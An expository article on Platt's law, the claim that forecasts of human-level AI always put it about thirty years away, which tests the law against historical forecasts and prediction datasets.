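# Platt's law and the claim that AGI is always thirty years away

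## What Platt's law claims and how it can be tested

Platt's law is the claim that any forecast of human-level artificial intelligence puts it about thirty years after the day of the forecast. People have been predicting dates for such machines since the first computers, and many of those dates have passed without one being built. The law is named after the writer Charles Platt, whose looser remark on the subject appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity* by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993). Its usual wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a researcher on the dangers of AI, who wrote in the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that any AI forecast will "put strong AI thirty years out from when the forecast ...". Yudkowsky was attacking a 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy whose median date was 2050. "Strong AI" is an older name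 for human-level AI; "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "high-level machine intelligence" are newer ones, though people often use these names for quite different machines.

If forecasters always put AGI thirty years away, the dates they give may be evidence about forecasters but not about AI. A forecast of 2020 made in 1990 and a forecast of 2050 made in 2020 would show that forecasters favor thirty years, but would not help anyone plan for AGI.

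### Distance and drift

Testing the law takes two measurements. The forecast distance is the predicted year minus the year the forecaster made the prediction, so a forecast of 2050 made in 2020 has a distance of 30. The drift rate is how many years the predicted date moves per calendar year. If forecasters name the year P₁ in year t₁ and P₂ in a later year t₂, the drift rate is (P₂ − P₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

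An invented example shows why both are necessary. Suppose Anna and Ben each publish a forecast in 1990, 2000 and 2010.

| Year of forecast | Anna's date | Anna's distance | Ben's date | Ben's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2020 | 30 | 2030 | 40 |
| 2000 | 2030 | 30 | 2030 | 30 |
| 2010 | 2040 | 30 | 2030 | 20 |

Anna's predicted date moves twenty years later over twenty years, so her drift rate is 1 and her distance stays at 30 years. Ben's date does not move, so his drift rate is 0 and his distance shrinks by one year each year. Anna follows Platt's law exactly, and Ben does not follow it at all. They give the same answer in 2000, so that year's answers alone cannot show which of them follows the law.

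The same is true of any single thirty-year forecast, including the one that provoked Yudkowsky. His imagined opponents make this point themselves when they say that a sound method might have pointed to 2050 in any year, and that they might have happened to write it up in 2020. Settling the matter requires either a second forecast from another year or a rerun of the method using only the information available in an earlier year.

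Most real series will fall between Anna and Ben. The distance changes by the drift rate minus one each year, so with a drift rate of 0.5, a distance of 30 years shrinks by six months a year and the predicted date arrives after sixty years. With a drift rate above 1, the distance grows. A negative rate means that forecasters have brought the date forward. For example, somebody who moves from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2025 has a drift rate of −2. Postponement alone is poor evidence for Platt's law, because every forecaster who pushes a date back has a positive drift rate, while the law requires a rate that stays close to 1 for a long time.

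Platt's law also requires the distance to be thirty years, which is a separate claim from the drift rate. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described much the same pattern with a distance of twenty years. He wrote that people in the 1940s often expected machines with general intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since been "receding at a rate of one year per year". That is a drift rate of 1. If Bostrom is right, Platt's law has the wrong number, but the worry behind it remains, because a date that is always twenty years away is no more useful than one that is always thirty years away.

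When a single person publishes several forecasts, the drift rate measures how that person changed their mind. But when a historian combines forecasts by different people, the rate can be 1 even if nobody postponed their predicted date. For example, one person might predict in 1990 that AGI will arrive in 2020, and another might predict in 2000 that it will arrive in 2030, with neither ever revising their forecast. "AGI is always thirty years away" would then describe the field's forecasts as a whole, but not those of any individual forecaster.

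### Three readings of the law

Yudkowsky's sentence uses the word "any", so read literally it means that every forecaster always says about thirty years. One clear exception is enough to refute the law on this reading, and exceptions are easy to find. Yudkowsky's dialogue includes one of his own forecasts, from 1999, which gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself past human level. That was 21 years away. A defender can stretch "about", but should say how far before looking at the data, since a range that includes both 20 and 50 years would exclude few forecasts that anyone finds plausible. Probably few people hold the literal reading. One commenter under Yudkowsky's dialogue defended the law by the standards of a "half in jest Law of Prediction", which seems a fair description of how most people use it.

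What that commenter had in mind is closer to a claim about the middle of the crowd: in every period, forecasts center on about thirty years, however widely they scatter. This typical-distance reading depends on medians. For one forecaster, the median forecast is the year by which they think arrival as likely as not. For a group it is the middle answer, with half the answers earlier and half later. Five forecasters with distances of 5, 12, 30, 70 and 200 years have a median distance of 30, so they satisfy the typical-distance reading perfectly, while four of the five break the literal one. (Their mean distance is 63 years, almost entirely because of the person who said 200, and that is the reason for preferring the median.)

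Medians well away from thirty years in any period would count against the typical-distance reading, as would medians that rise or fall steadily from one period to the next. Each period needs its own median because pooling can hide differences between periods. If forecasts from the 1960s centered on 15 years and forecasts from the 2000s on 45, pooling equal numbers of each could give a median near 30, even though the data contradict the law. The forecasters in each period must also be comparable. Enthusiasts who volunteer a prediction in a magazine and researchers who answer a questionnaire may differ for reasons unrelated to the decade.

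Even in a well-run survey, the median year depends partly on the analyst's choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the median is calculated for a large survey of AI researchers that ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a continuous curve to each respondent's three points, then combines all the curves into one. Both steps require judgment, so two analysts can get different medians from the same answers. A difference of a few years between two surveys' medians is therefore weak evidence of drift unless both surveys were analysed in the same way.

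Yudkowsky meant something stronger than a regularity. Later in the dialogue he describes thirty years as "the time that ends up sounding 'reasonable' to would-be forecasters". On this bias reading, forecasters choose thirty years because it sounds right, and the evidence has little to do with it. This is a claim about causes, so a table of distances cannot establish it. A constant median of thirty years could come from bias or from honest people who, at each date, had learned little about how much work remained. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, concluded in her notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014) that unchanging distances only weakly support the idea that incentives drive predictions.

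Bostrom suggests a motive that would support the bias reading, though he is explaining a figure of twenty years. A date that far off is near enough to attract attention but leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It may also be close to the end of the forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and the discussion below Grace's notes includes a warning that one can find incentives to explain whatever date people predict. Bostrom's reasons would need only slight adjustment to explain thirty years, or fifteen. A better test would be to work out which distance a given motive favors before looking at the forecasts.

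The bias reading would be weakened if forecasters predicted a shorter wait after a surprising advance and a longer one after a long disappointment, or if the same people predicted very different waits for an easy target and a hard one. Either pattern would show that forecasts depend on more than how the number sounds. If forecasters said thirty years regardless of the target or the news, that would strongly support the bias reading.

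### What the forecasters are forecasting

That last test requires knowing what the target was, which is often poorly recorded. Definitions of human-level AI differ enough to shift a forecast by decades.

The oldest is a conversation test of the kind that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot reliably tell it from a person. A machine might pass without being able to do a job. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) instead asked experts about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The words "most" and "typical" make this test easier to pass. The survey that Adamczewski analyzed uses neither word. AI Impacts, the research group behind that survey, defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every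 task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

The last two definitions produced very different forecasts in the 2023 survey. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the median for high-level machine intelligence as 2047, and the median for full automation of labor as some 69 years later. The forecast distance was thus 24 years on one wording and about 93 on the other, within one profession and one year. One would expect the two dates to be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether anybody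 has bought them. Someone could therefore use the same survey to confirm Platt's law, by quoting the 24 years as near enough to thirty, or to refute it, by quoting the 93.

The two questions should have almost the same answer, so a gap that large also gives reason to doubt that respondents had a settled date in mind before the survey.

Superintelligence would come later still. Müller and Bostrom quote Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. They asked AI researchers how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once human-level AI existed. According to Grace's summary, the combined answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. A forecaster who thinks along those lines could put human-level AI twenty years away and superintelligence forty years away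 without contradiction. Vinge's thirty-year forecast was for greater-than-human intelligence, so it is a different prediction from a thirty-year forecast of strong AI.

Differing definitions of AI can make forecasts appear to drift. Suppose that somebody in 1990 expects a machine to pass a conversation test by 2020, and somebody in 2010 expects machines to be able to do every job by 2040. Both forecasts are 30 years ahead, so a table that lists both under "AI" gives a drift rate of 1, even though neither person has postponed anything. If the usual definition grows more demanding as machines improve, a field could make steady progress and still appear to be thirty years from its goal.

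### "In thirty years" and "within thirty years"

Loose wording can have an equally large effect. Someone who expects AI "in thirty years" is giving a likely date, while someone who expects it "within thirty years" is giving the latest date and may well think fifteen years is more likely.

Vinge's paper contains both kinds of statement. In the abstract, written in 1993, he predicts the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. In the body, he gives calendar years to avoid "relative-time ambiguity", since "the next thirty years" has no fixed end once people repeat the phrase without its date. He writes that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is 12 to 37 years from 1993, with a midpoint of about 25. A compiler could therefore record the forecast as 30 years by treating the deadline as the predicted date, as 25 by taking the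 middle of the range, or as 15 by halving the deadline, and only the first fits Platt's law exactly.

Anyone who compiles predictions has to decide which dates a loosely worded statement implies. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public statements that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned, gives an example. People who say that AI will come "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" probably do not mean dates fifty years apart, but an earlier reading of the same statements, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, could separate them by that much. AI Impacts instead records the earliest year from which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not, and the latest year for which it implies that AI is less likely than not. For "AI will arrive in about 2045", both are 2045. AI Impacts points out that this rule records someone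 who remarks that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 at 3000, however soon they expect it.

The wording of a question can also determine the date recorded. If an interviewer asks whether there will be AI in 2060, and a respondent who privately expects it by 2020 says yes, the entry under the AI Impacts rule is 2060. A researcher who always asked about a date thirty years ahead, and mostly heard yes, would therefore record many thirty-year forecasts from people who had not chosen that number. Surveyors can avoid this by asking for the year at which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, which is the figure needed to test the typical-distance reading. Most of the early forecasters were never asked that question, so the only evidence of their expectations is what they wrote.

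## Individual forecasts from 1950 to 2005 and the source of the law

The best-known early forecasts come from a handful of people, most of whom expected human-level AI in less than thirty years. Turing was more cautious. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives his 1950 forecast as a 30% pass rate on his conversation test by 2000, 50 years later. This target was easier than most later ones, because a machine could meet it and still fail the test more often than not. If Turing thought that doing everything a person can do would be harder, he expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years.

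### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

In research for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many predictions. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when some of the field's founders thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades of work. One reason was that several of them believed a program that could play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Some also expected to learn fairly soon how people think, and then to copy it.

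Herbert Simon, one of those founders, said in a 1957 talk that machines would handle the whole range of problems that human minds deal with "in a visible future". He gave no date for this, though in the same talk he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he gave a date, writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote that line without the rest of the passage, in which Simon lists work that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment, jobs that depend on face-to-face contact and some kinds of problem solving.

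Muehlhauser takes the list as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. The list doesn't settle the question, because Simon was writing about comparative advantage, which depends on relative costs. People could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still do better to leave the typing to him. Simon's forecast can therefore be counted, with some doubt, as a prediction of human-level AI within 20 years.

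The mathematician I. J. Good published at least four forecasts, enough to measure his drift rate. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years.

This guess was conditional on somebody building the brain within a hundred years, which Good thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. An overall median also has to allow for the chance that nobody succeeds in that time. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that "odds on" meant 60%, and that Good's range implied a one in six chance that success within the century would take more than thirty years. The overall chance of a brain within thirty years would then be 0.6 × 5/6, or 50%, and Good's median would be thirty years instead of twenty. Higher odds of success would bring the median back toward twenty. The most quotable number in a forecast may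 therefore differ noticeably from the median, which the typical-distance reading is based on.

In 1962 Good gave a single year, 1978, for a series of steps. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, and then of the baby Newton or better. They would educate this last machine and ask it to design its successor. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. By 1970 his date for such a machine was "c. 1994 ± 10".

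In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's forecast date moved sixteen years later, a drift rate of 2. Measured from the middle of his 1959 range, the rate is about 1.4. Both rates are above the 1 that Platt's law requires, though what he was forecasting changed enough to account for some of the movement. His 1965 forecast cannot be used in this calculation because it gives only a latest date. Someone who expected the machine in 1978 could also agree that it would probably exist by 2000.

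Marvin Minsky, another founder, made vaguer forecasts. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime", which gives neither a date nor a probability. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation usually means twenty to thirty years, so this may be close to the thirty years of Platt's law, but it is again a latest date.

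The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach, writing in *Life* magazine, quoted him as expecting human-level AI in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, and there are good reasons to believe him. As Muehlhauser points out, Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about. Darrach also wrote that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that the team never demonstrated anything for him. Any list of forecasts should leave the quotation out.

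Minsky later said that at the time he had really agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest endorsement of this view by Minsky that Muehlhauser found dates from 1981, so it may reflect what Minsky had learned since. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Thirty years falls within that range, but so does almost every other forecast, and nobody can infer McCarthy's median from it.

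Not everyone in the 1960s was as hopeful as Simon and Good. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and he added that the wait might be much longer. The computer scientists whom Donald Michie surveyed in 1972 disagreed widely about human-level AI. After about 1973, according to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier forecasts had gone so badly. That leaves a gap in the record between 1970 and the late 1980s. Researchers who thought human-level AI was a century away had little reason to publish a date, so the surviving forecasts could easily give shorter timelines than researchers typically expected.

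### Forecasts from computer hardware

The next well-known forecast came from the roboticist Hans Moravec in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated the human brain's computing power at about 10 trillion operations per second, scaling up from the retina because researchers understood its computations in the most detail. He then extended the historical trend in computing power to estimate when a supercomputer would be that fast. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, puts that date at about 2010, 22 years after the book, and treats it as Moravec's forecast for strong AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so Moravec was almost exactly right about the hardware, but strong AI did not arrive with it.

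Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, wrote in about 1993 that the same book predicted machines equal to people by 2040, which would be 52 years ahead. Both dates could be right if 2010 was the date for the first supercomputer that was fast enough and 2040 was the date for robots that match people in practice. Someone compiling forecasts who must enter one number for Moravec could therefore choose 22 or 52 years.

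In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile in *Wired* magazine, Moravec described how his dates had moved. In the 1970s he had thought an array of cheap microcomputers might match a human by the mid-1980s. In about 1978 he did a more careful calculation and decided that it would take another twenty years and a supercomputer. Later he collected 100 data points on the progress of computers and compared the retina with computer vision programs. By the time of the interview, he expected that in 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. He expected the first general-purpose robots, which would repair cars and clean bathrooms, in 2010. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he gave 2050 as the date by which robot brains would start to rival human intelligence.

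From 1978 to 1999, Moravec's predicted date moved 52 years, from about 1998 to 2050. That is a drift rate of about 2.5, and his forecast distance grew from 20 years to 51.

Moravec's reasons for changing his forecasts suggest that he, at least, did not pick a distance because it sounded reasonable. He attributed the changes to better calculations. He had also spent most of the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room, and by 1979 it took five hours to travel 90 feet and arrived three times out of four. Someone who pushes his date back after that kind of experience is responding to evidence. However, this is one man's account of himself, given many years later.

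Vinge used the same hardware trend for his 1993 forecast and cited *Mind Children* for it, so the two forecasts are not independent. He also reported on an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where the participants disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another thought they might fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion.

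Those views lead to very different dates. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec reckons that computing power grows about a thousandfold every ten years. At that pace, the first minority would wait ten years for the hardware and the second about 33. Neither figure includes time for writing the software, which Vinge expected to involve "lots of false starts". He thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains. He also listed routes to superhuman intelligence that do not require a thinking machine of the usual kind, such as links between people and computers or biological improvements to the brain. These other routes, along with his higher target, make the forecast most closely associated with the law an awkward example of a forecast about strong AI.

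Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of 2020 belongs with these. He had read *Mind Children* at twelve and begun writing about computing trends and strong AI at sixteen. He gave no probabilities. He also predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. In the 2021 dialogue, he somewhat reluctantly counts himself among those who tried this sort of forecast and failed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2001, but his estimate of the brain's computing power was 2,000 times Moravec's. He predicted that a computer with that capacity would cost $1,000 in 2023, a distance of 22 years. That forecast was about the price of computing, and his date for human-level AI was 2029. The blog post *How's that Singularity coming along?* (2006) notes that he gave the 2029 date several times in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and that he had bet on it in 2002. The bet, with the software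 entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, was about whether a machine would pass Turing's test. Kurzweil's date stayed the same between the bet and the book, so his distance fell from 27 years to 24 and his drift rate was 0.

### How many of the forecasts are near thirty years?

The table below lists these forecasts in order. It leaves out statements with no time limit and the disputed quotation from *Life*. "Up to" marks a latest date.

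| Year | Forecaster | What was to happen | Date given | Distance in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | 30% pass rate on a conversation test | 2000 | 50 |
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain | about 1979 | 20 (13 to 30) |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines able to do any human work | by 1980 | up to 20 |
| 1962 | Good | A machine that designs its successor | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | up to 35 |
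| 1967 | Minsky | AI "substantially solved" | within a generation | no figure |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | about 1994 | 24 (14 to 34) |
| 1988 | Moravec | Strong AI | 2010 (or 2040) | 22 (or 52) |
| 1993 | Vinge | Means to create superhuman intelligence | by 2023 | up to 30 |
| 1995 | Moravec | Robots at least as good as people at every job | 2040 | 45 |
| 1999 | Moravec | Robot brains start to rival people | by 2050 | up to 51 |
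| 1999 | Yudkowsky | AI improves itself past human level | 2020 | 21 |
| 2001 | Kurzweil | Brain-level computing power for $1,000 | 2023 | 22 |
| 2002 | Kurzweil | A machine passes Turing's test | by 2029 | up to 27 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Human-level AI | by 2029 | up to 24 |

Fourteen of the fifteen forecasts have a distance in years. If Moravec's 1988 forecast is counted as 22 years, only three of the fourteen are within five years of thirty: Good's in 1965, Vinge's in 1993 and Kurzweil's in 2002. Minsky's would be a fourth if his "generation" was at least 25 years long.

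Those three matches are weaker than they look, because all three forecasts give latest dates. Three years earlier, Good's best guess had been only 16 years ahead. The middle of Vinge's more careful window was only about 25 years away, at the edge of the 25-to-35-year band. Kurzweil kept to a fixed date, and any fixed date that starts far enough away will be in that band for about a decade. His bet would have fallen outside it if he had made it in 2005.

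Bostrom's figure of twenty years fits these forecasts better than thirty does. Eight of the fourteen put AGI 15 to 25 years away, and the median is 24 years.

These forecasts can still be read as partly supporting the law. The median distance is 22 years for the six forecasts made before 1971 and 25.5 years for the eight made from 1988 onward, so human-level AI remained about as far away even though the later forecasts came, on average, some 37 years after the earlier ones. This resembles the typical-distance reading of the law, but with a smaller number. Reading Moravec's 1988 forecast as 2040 raises the later median to 28.5 years, which is close to thirty. But the groups are too small to establish a pattern, since a different reading of one book can move a median by three years.

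These forecasts are also a poor sample. Ten of the fourteen distances come from Good, Moravec and Kurzweil. The early forecasts became famous partly because they failed, and short forecasts fail sooner. A 1960 forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2040 has not failed yet, so it is much less likely to appear in a history of AI hype. Around 2012, researchers began to assemble larger collections of predictions to improve on lists like this one.

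### What Charles Platt pointed out

Charles Platt was born in London in 1945 and moved to the United States in 1970. He writes science fiction and science journalism, and he contributed often to *Wired* in the 1990s. He is not an AI researcher, and his only connection with the law is one sentence in brackets that somebody else wrote.

Vinge wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence "during the next thirty years". He then credited Platt with observing that AI enthusiasts had been "making claims like this for the last thirty years". He cited only a "Private Communication" from Platt, so readers have Vinge's paraphrase but no letter, article or date to check it against.

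Thirty years in Vinge's sentence is how long enthusiasts had been making the claims, whereas in Yudkowsky's version it is how far ahead the claims put AGI. The two are easy to confuse because Vinge used the same number for both within a few lines. If enthusiasts had said "in ten years" every year since 1963, Vinge's sentence could be true and Yudkowsky's would be false.

How close Vinge's report is to the law that Yudkowsky attributed to Platt depends on what "claims like this" means. The phrase might mean claims that superhuman machines are coming soon, or claims that they are coming within thirty years. On the second reading, the report and the law are very similar.

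Vinge's next sentence gives some support to the stricter interpretation. To avoid ambiguity, he names the years 2005 and 2030. That window is still open, although the thirty years in his abstract ran out in 2023. Naming years makes sense if Platt was complaining about phrases such as "the next thirty years", so it seems likely that Vinge understood him to be objecting to dates that keep receding, which is the drift part of the law. The sentence does not show that Platt thought the distance was always thirty years, because "in the next ten years" is ambiguous in the same way.

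The forecasts support the looser interpretation of Platt's claim, that enthusiasts had been promising AI in the near future since the early 1960s. McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963, thirty years before Vinge's talk, and Moravec later wrote that its "then-plausible goal" was a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1962 Good expected his machine in 16 years, and in 1970 he expected it in 24. Most of the famous forecasts of the period contradict the stricter interpretation, that enthusiasts kept saying AI was thirty years away.

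At least one early reader took the sentence in the looser way. *How's that Singularity coming along?* quotes Vinge's remark about Platt and gives it as a reason to doubt Kurzweil's date, because strong AI "has been just around the corner for a long time". The post does not mention a law or a constant distance of thirty years. Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky's dialogue introduced the idea as "a law generalized by Charles Platt" and cited Vinge's talk for it. Going from a remark about a long history of similar claims to a rule about every forecast was a large step, and the dialogue cited nothing by Platt to support it.

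Platt's own articles from the 1990s do not state the law either. In *What's It Mean to Be Human, Anyway?* (1995), he described competing in the Loebner contest, an annual version of Turing's test in which judges had to tell five people from five programs. He won a prize as the "most human human" by being "moody, irritable, and obnoxious". None of the programs convinced a judge, though three judges mistook one of the other people for a program. Platt concluded that there was no risk, for the time being, of a program passing for a person. He gave no date for when that might change and did not discuss how other people had chosen their dates.

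*Superhumanism*, Platt's profile of Moravec, comes closer. Platt asked Moravec about the time scale, and the answer was an example of a date that keeps moving, but Platt printed it without drawing a general conclusion. The profile also quotes Vinge praising Moravec for going beyond the "wildest extremes" of other technological optimists, so Platt and Vinge were still in touch two years after the talk. No known text by Platt from the 1980s states the law. One may exist, but neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky cites anything Platt published.

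Yudkowsky guesses in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Vinge put "within thirty years" in his abstract as a self-deprecating allusion to Platt. On this reading, Vinge was telling people who had already heard forecasts of strong AI in thirty years that they should predict superintelligence in thirty years instead. Yudkowsky therefore treats 2005 to 2030 as Vinge's real forecast, though he admits that only Vinge could confirm the guess.

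There are reasons to doubt that Vinge was alluding to a private conversation. Few readers could have recognized the allusion, at least until they reached the bracketed sentence later in the paper. He also wrote that his date rested largely on the hardware trend. He was not attached to the number either, since he wrote elsewhere in the paper that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty".

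If the conjecture is right, however, Vinge's forecast should not count as evidence for Platt's law, even though it is the only one in the table exactly thirty years ahead. He would have taken the number from Platt's remark as a joke about the other forecasts.

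## Collections of public predictions, 2007 to 2015

Some of the earliest attempts to collect predictions about thinking machines tested the Maes-Garreau law rather than Platt's law. The Maes-Garreau law holds that people predict that wonderful technologies will arrive at about the time they themselves expect to die. It is named after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and the journalist Joel Garreau.

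### The Maes-Garreau law

Maes noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she found everyone she could who had publicly predicted this and compared each person's predicted date with the year they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check this.

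Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named the Maes-Garreau law in his essay *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He and a researcher gathered all the predictions they could find of when the singularity, the arrival of superhuman AI, would happen. Half of the dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100. Kelly's version of the law is looser than what Maes observed. She found dates close to the end of each person's life, while he claimed only that most favorable predictions fall somewhere before it. His own count falls short of that claim, since half is not a majority.

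The Maes-Garreau law could produce Platt's law as a side effect. Suppose that forecasters are typically fifty, expect to live to eighty and predict that AI will arrive in the year they die. A fifty-year-old in 1990 would say 2020 and another in 2010 would say 2040, so the predicted date would stay thirty years away. Telling the two laws apart requires comparing forecasters of different ages. Under the Maes-Garreau law, a seventy-year-old should expect AI twenty years sooner than a fifty-year-old does, while under Platt's law age should make no difference.

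The evidence on age favors Platt's law. In its collection of public predictions, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and how many years ahead they forecast. If everybody expected the same lifespan and followed the Maes-Garreau law exactly, the correlation would be −1. The mean predicted date is 2067 but the median is 2037, because the collection includes some extreme values. These can distort a correlation, so a modest effect of age is still possible.

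Extreme values have less effect on a simple count. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that only 12 of 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Some of those 12 probably did so by chance. For example, a 58-year-old who expects to live to 80 and thinks AI is 20 years away fits the law even if they never considered their own death when making the prediction.

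Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that a wish to avoid death should most affect forecasts of technologies that might save the forecaster directly. Copying a mind into a computer would do that, but human-level AI by itself would not. AI Impacts also takes the absence of the effect as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI forecasts. As another check, it suggests testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

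### How 95 statements became dates

Armstrong and Sotala used predictions collected by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers who worked for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter searched the literature from 1950 to 2012 and assembled 257 predictions about AI. "Prediction" was used broadly enough to include arguments, such as that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Only 95 of the 257 could be read as giving a date for human-level AI.

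Few of the 95 predictions came with a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, which he called the median. He explained his rules in *AI timeline prediction data*. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. For a group of experts, he used the middle expert's answer. When somebody had predicted only superintelligence, or something short of human-level AI, he left the date unchanged, because the list had roughly equal numbers of each.

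Phrases such as "within thirty years" were harder to interpret, so Armstrong read the surrounding text to judge whether the forecaster meant a range or an end date. He published the data with and without his medians, and asked readers to settle on their criteria before making their own estimates. One entry was his own forecast from 2007, which gave 2207 as the date. He counted it as a non-expert's prediction and said he no longer stood by it.

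The most common distance was 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions. Armstrong had started with the stereotype that people put new technologies 20 to 30 years away, but in his blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), he reported that 15 to 25 years fitted better. After he excluded the 12 predictions more than 75 years ahead, 40% of the rest were 15 to 25 years ahead and 50% were 15 to 30 years ahead, which leaves only about 10% between 26 and 30 years. Year for year, forecasts of 26 to 30 years were about half as common as those of 15 to 25 years, which fits poorly with Platt's law that thirty years is the favorite forecast.

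The peak itself is also not strong evidence of a favorite number. Armstrong chose the band after seeing the data, and any set of forecasts has to be densest somewhere. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the band. Armstrong and Sotala at one point called the pattern "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates. Two years later, Armstrong and colleagues used the same 95 predictions but described the pattern as "a strong tendency".

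The coding may have created part of the peak. When Armstrong read a phrase such as "within forty years" as a range, it went into the data as twenty years. Coded this way, deadlines of thirty to fifty years all fall between fifteen and twenty-five years.

### The mistaken finding about experts

The 2012 paper is best known for claiming that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) had predicted AI in 16 to 25 years. They took the similarity as a strong hint that both groups might be using similar psychological procedures. This would have supported the bias reading of Platt's law, because if knowing about AI doesn't change the date people predict, they probably don't base the date on what they know.

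The comparison turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which covered both experts who offered only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. This entry appeared 62 times, exactly the number of experts in the paper. Sotala thought these entries must have been counted as the experts by mistake, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong.

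The two groups therefore overlapped. Moravec, Good, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. Brad Darrach, the journalist who attributed the three-to-eight-year forecast to Minsky, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, but she thought the groups were mixed too arbitrarily to reveal much about experts.

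Armstrong then repeated the analysis with four groups, using the data that AI Impacts had edited. "AGI researchers" are people who work on general intelligence rather than other areas of AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

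He concluded that every group except "others" still tended to favor 10 to 25 years, but warned that the data were extremely sparse. There were only 13 AGI researchers, so their 54% is seven people. The tendency is hard to see among the other AI researchers, because almost as many of them put AI more than 75 years away as put it 10 to 25 years away.

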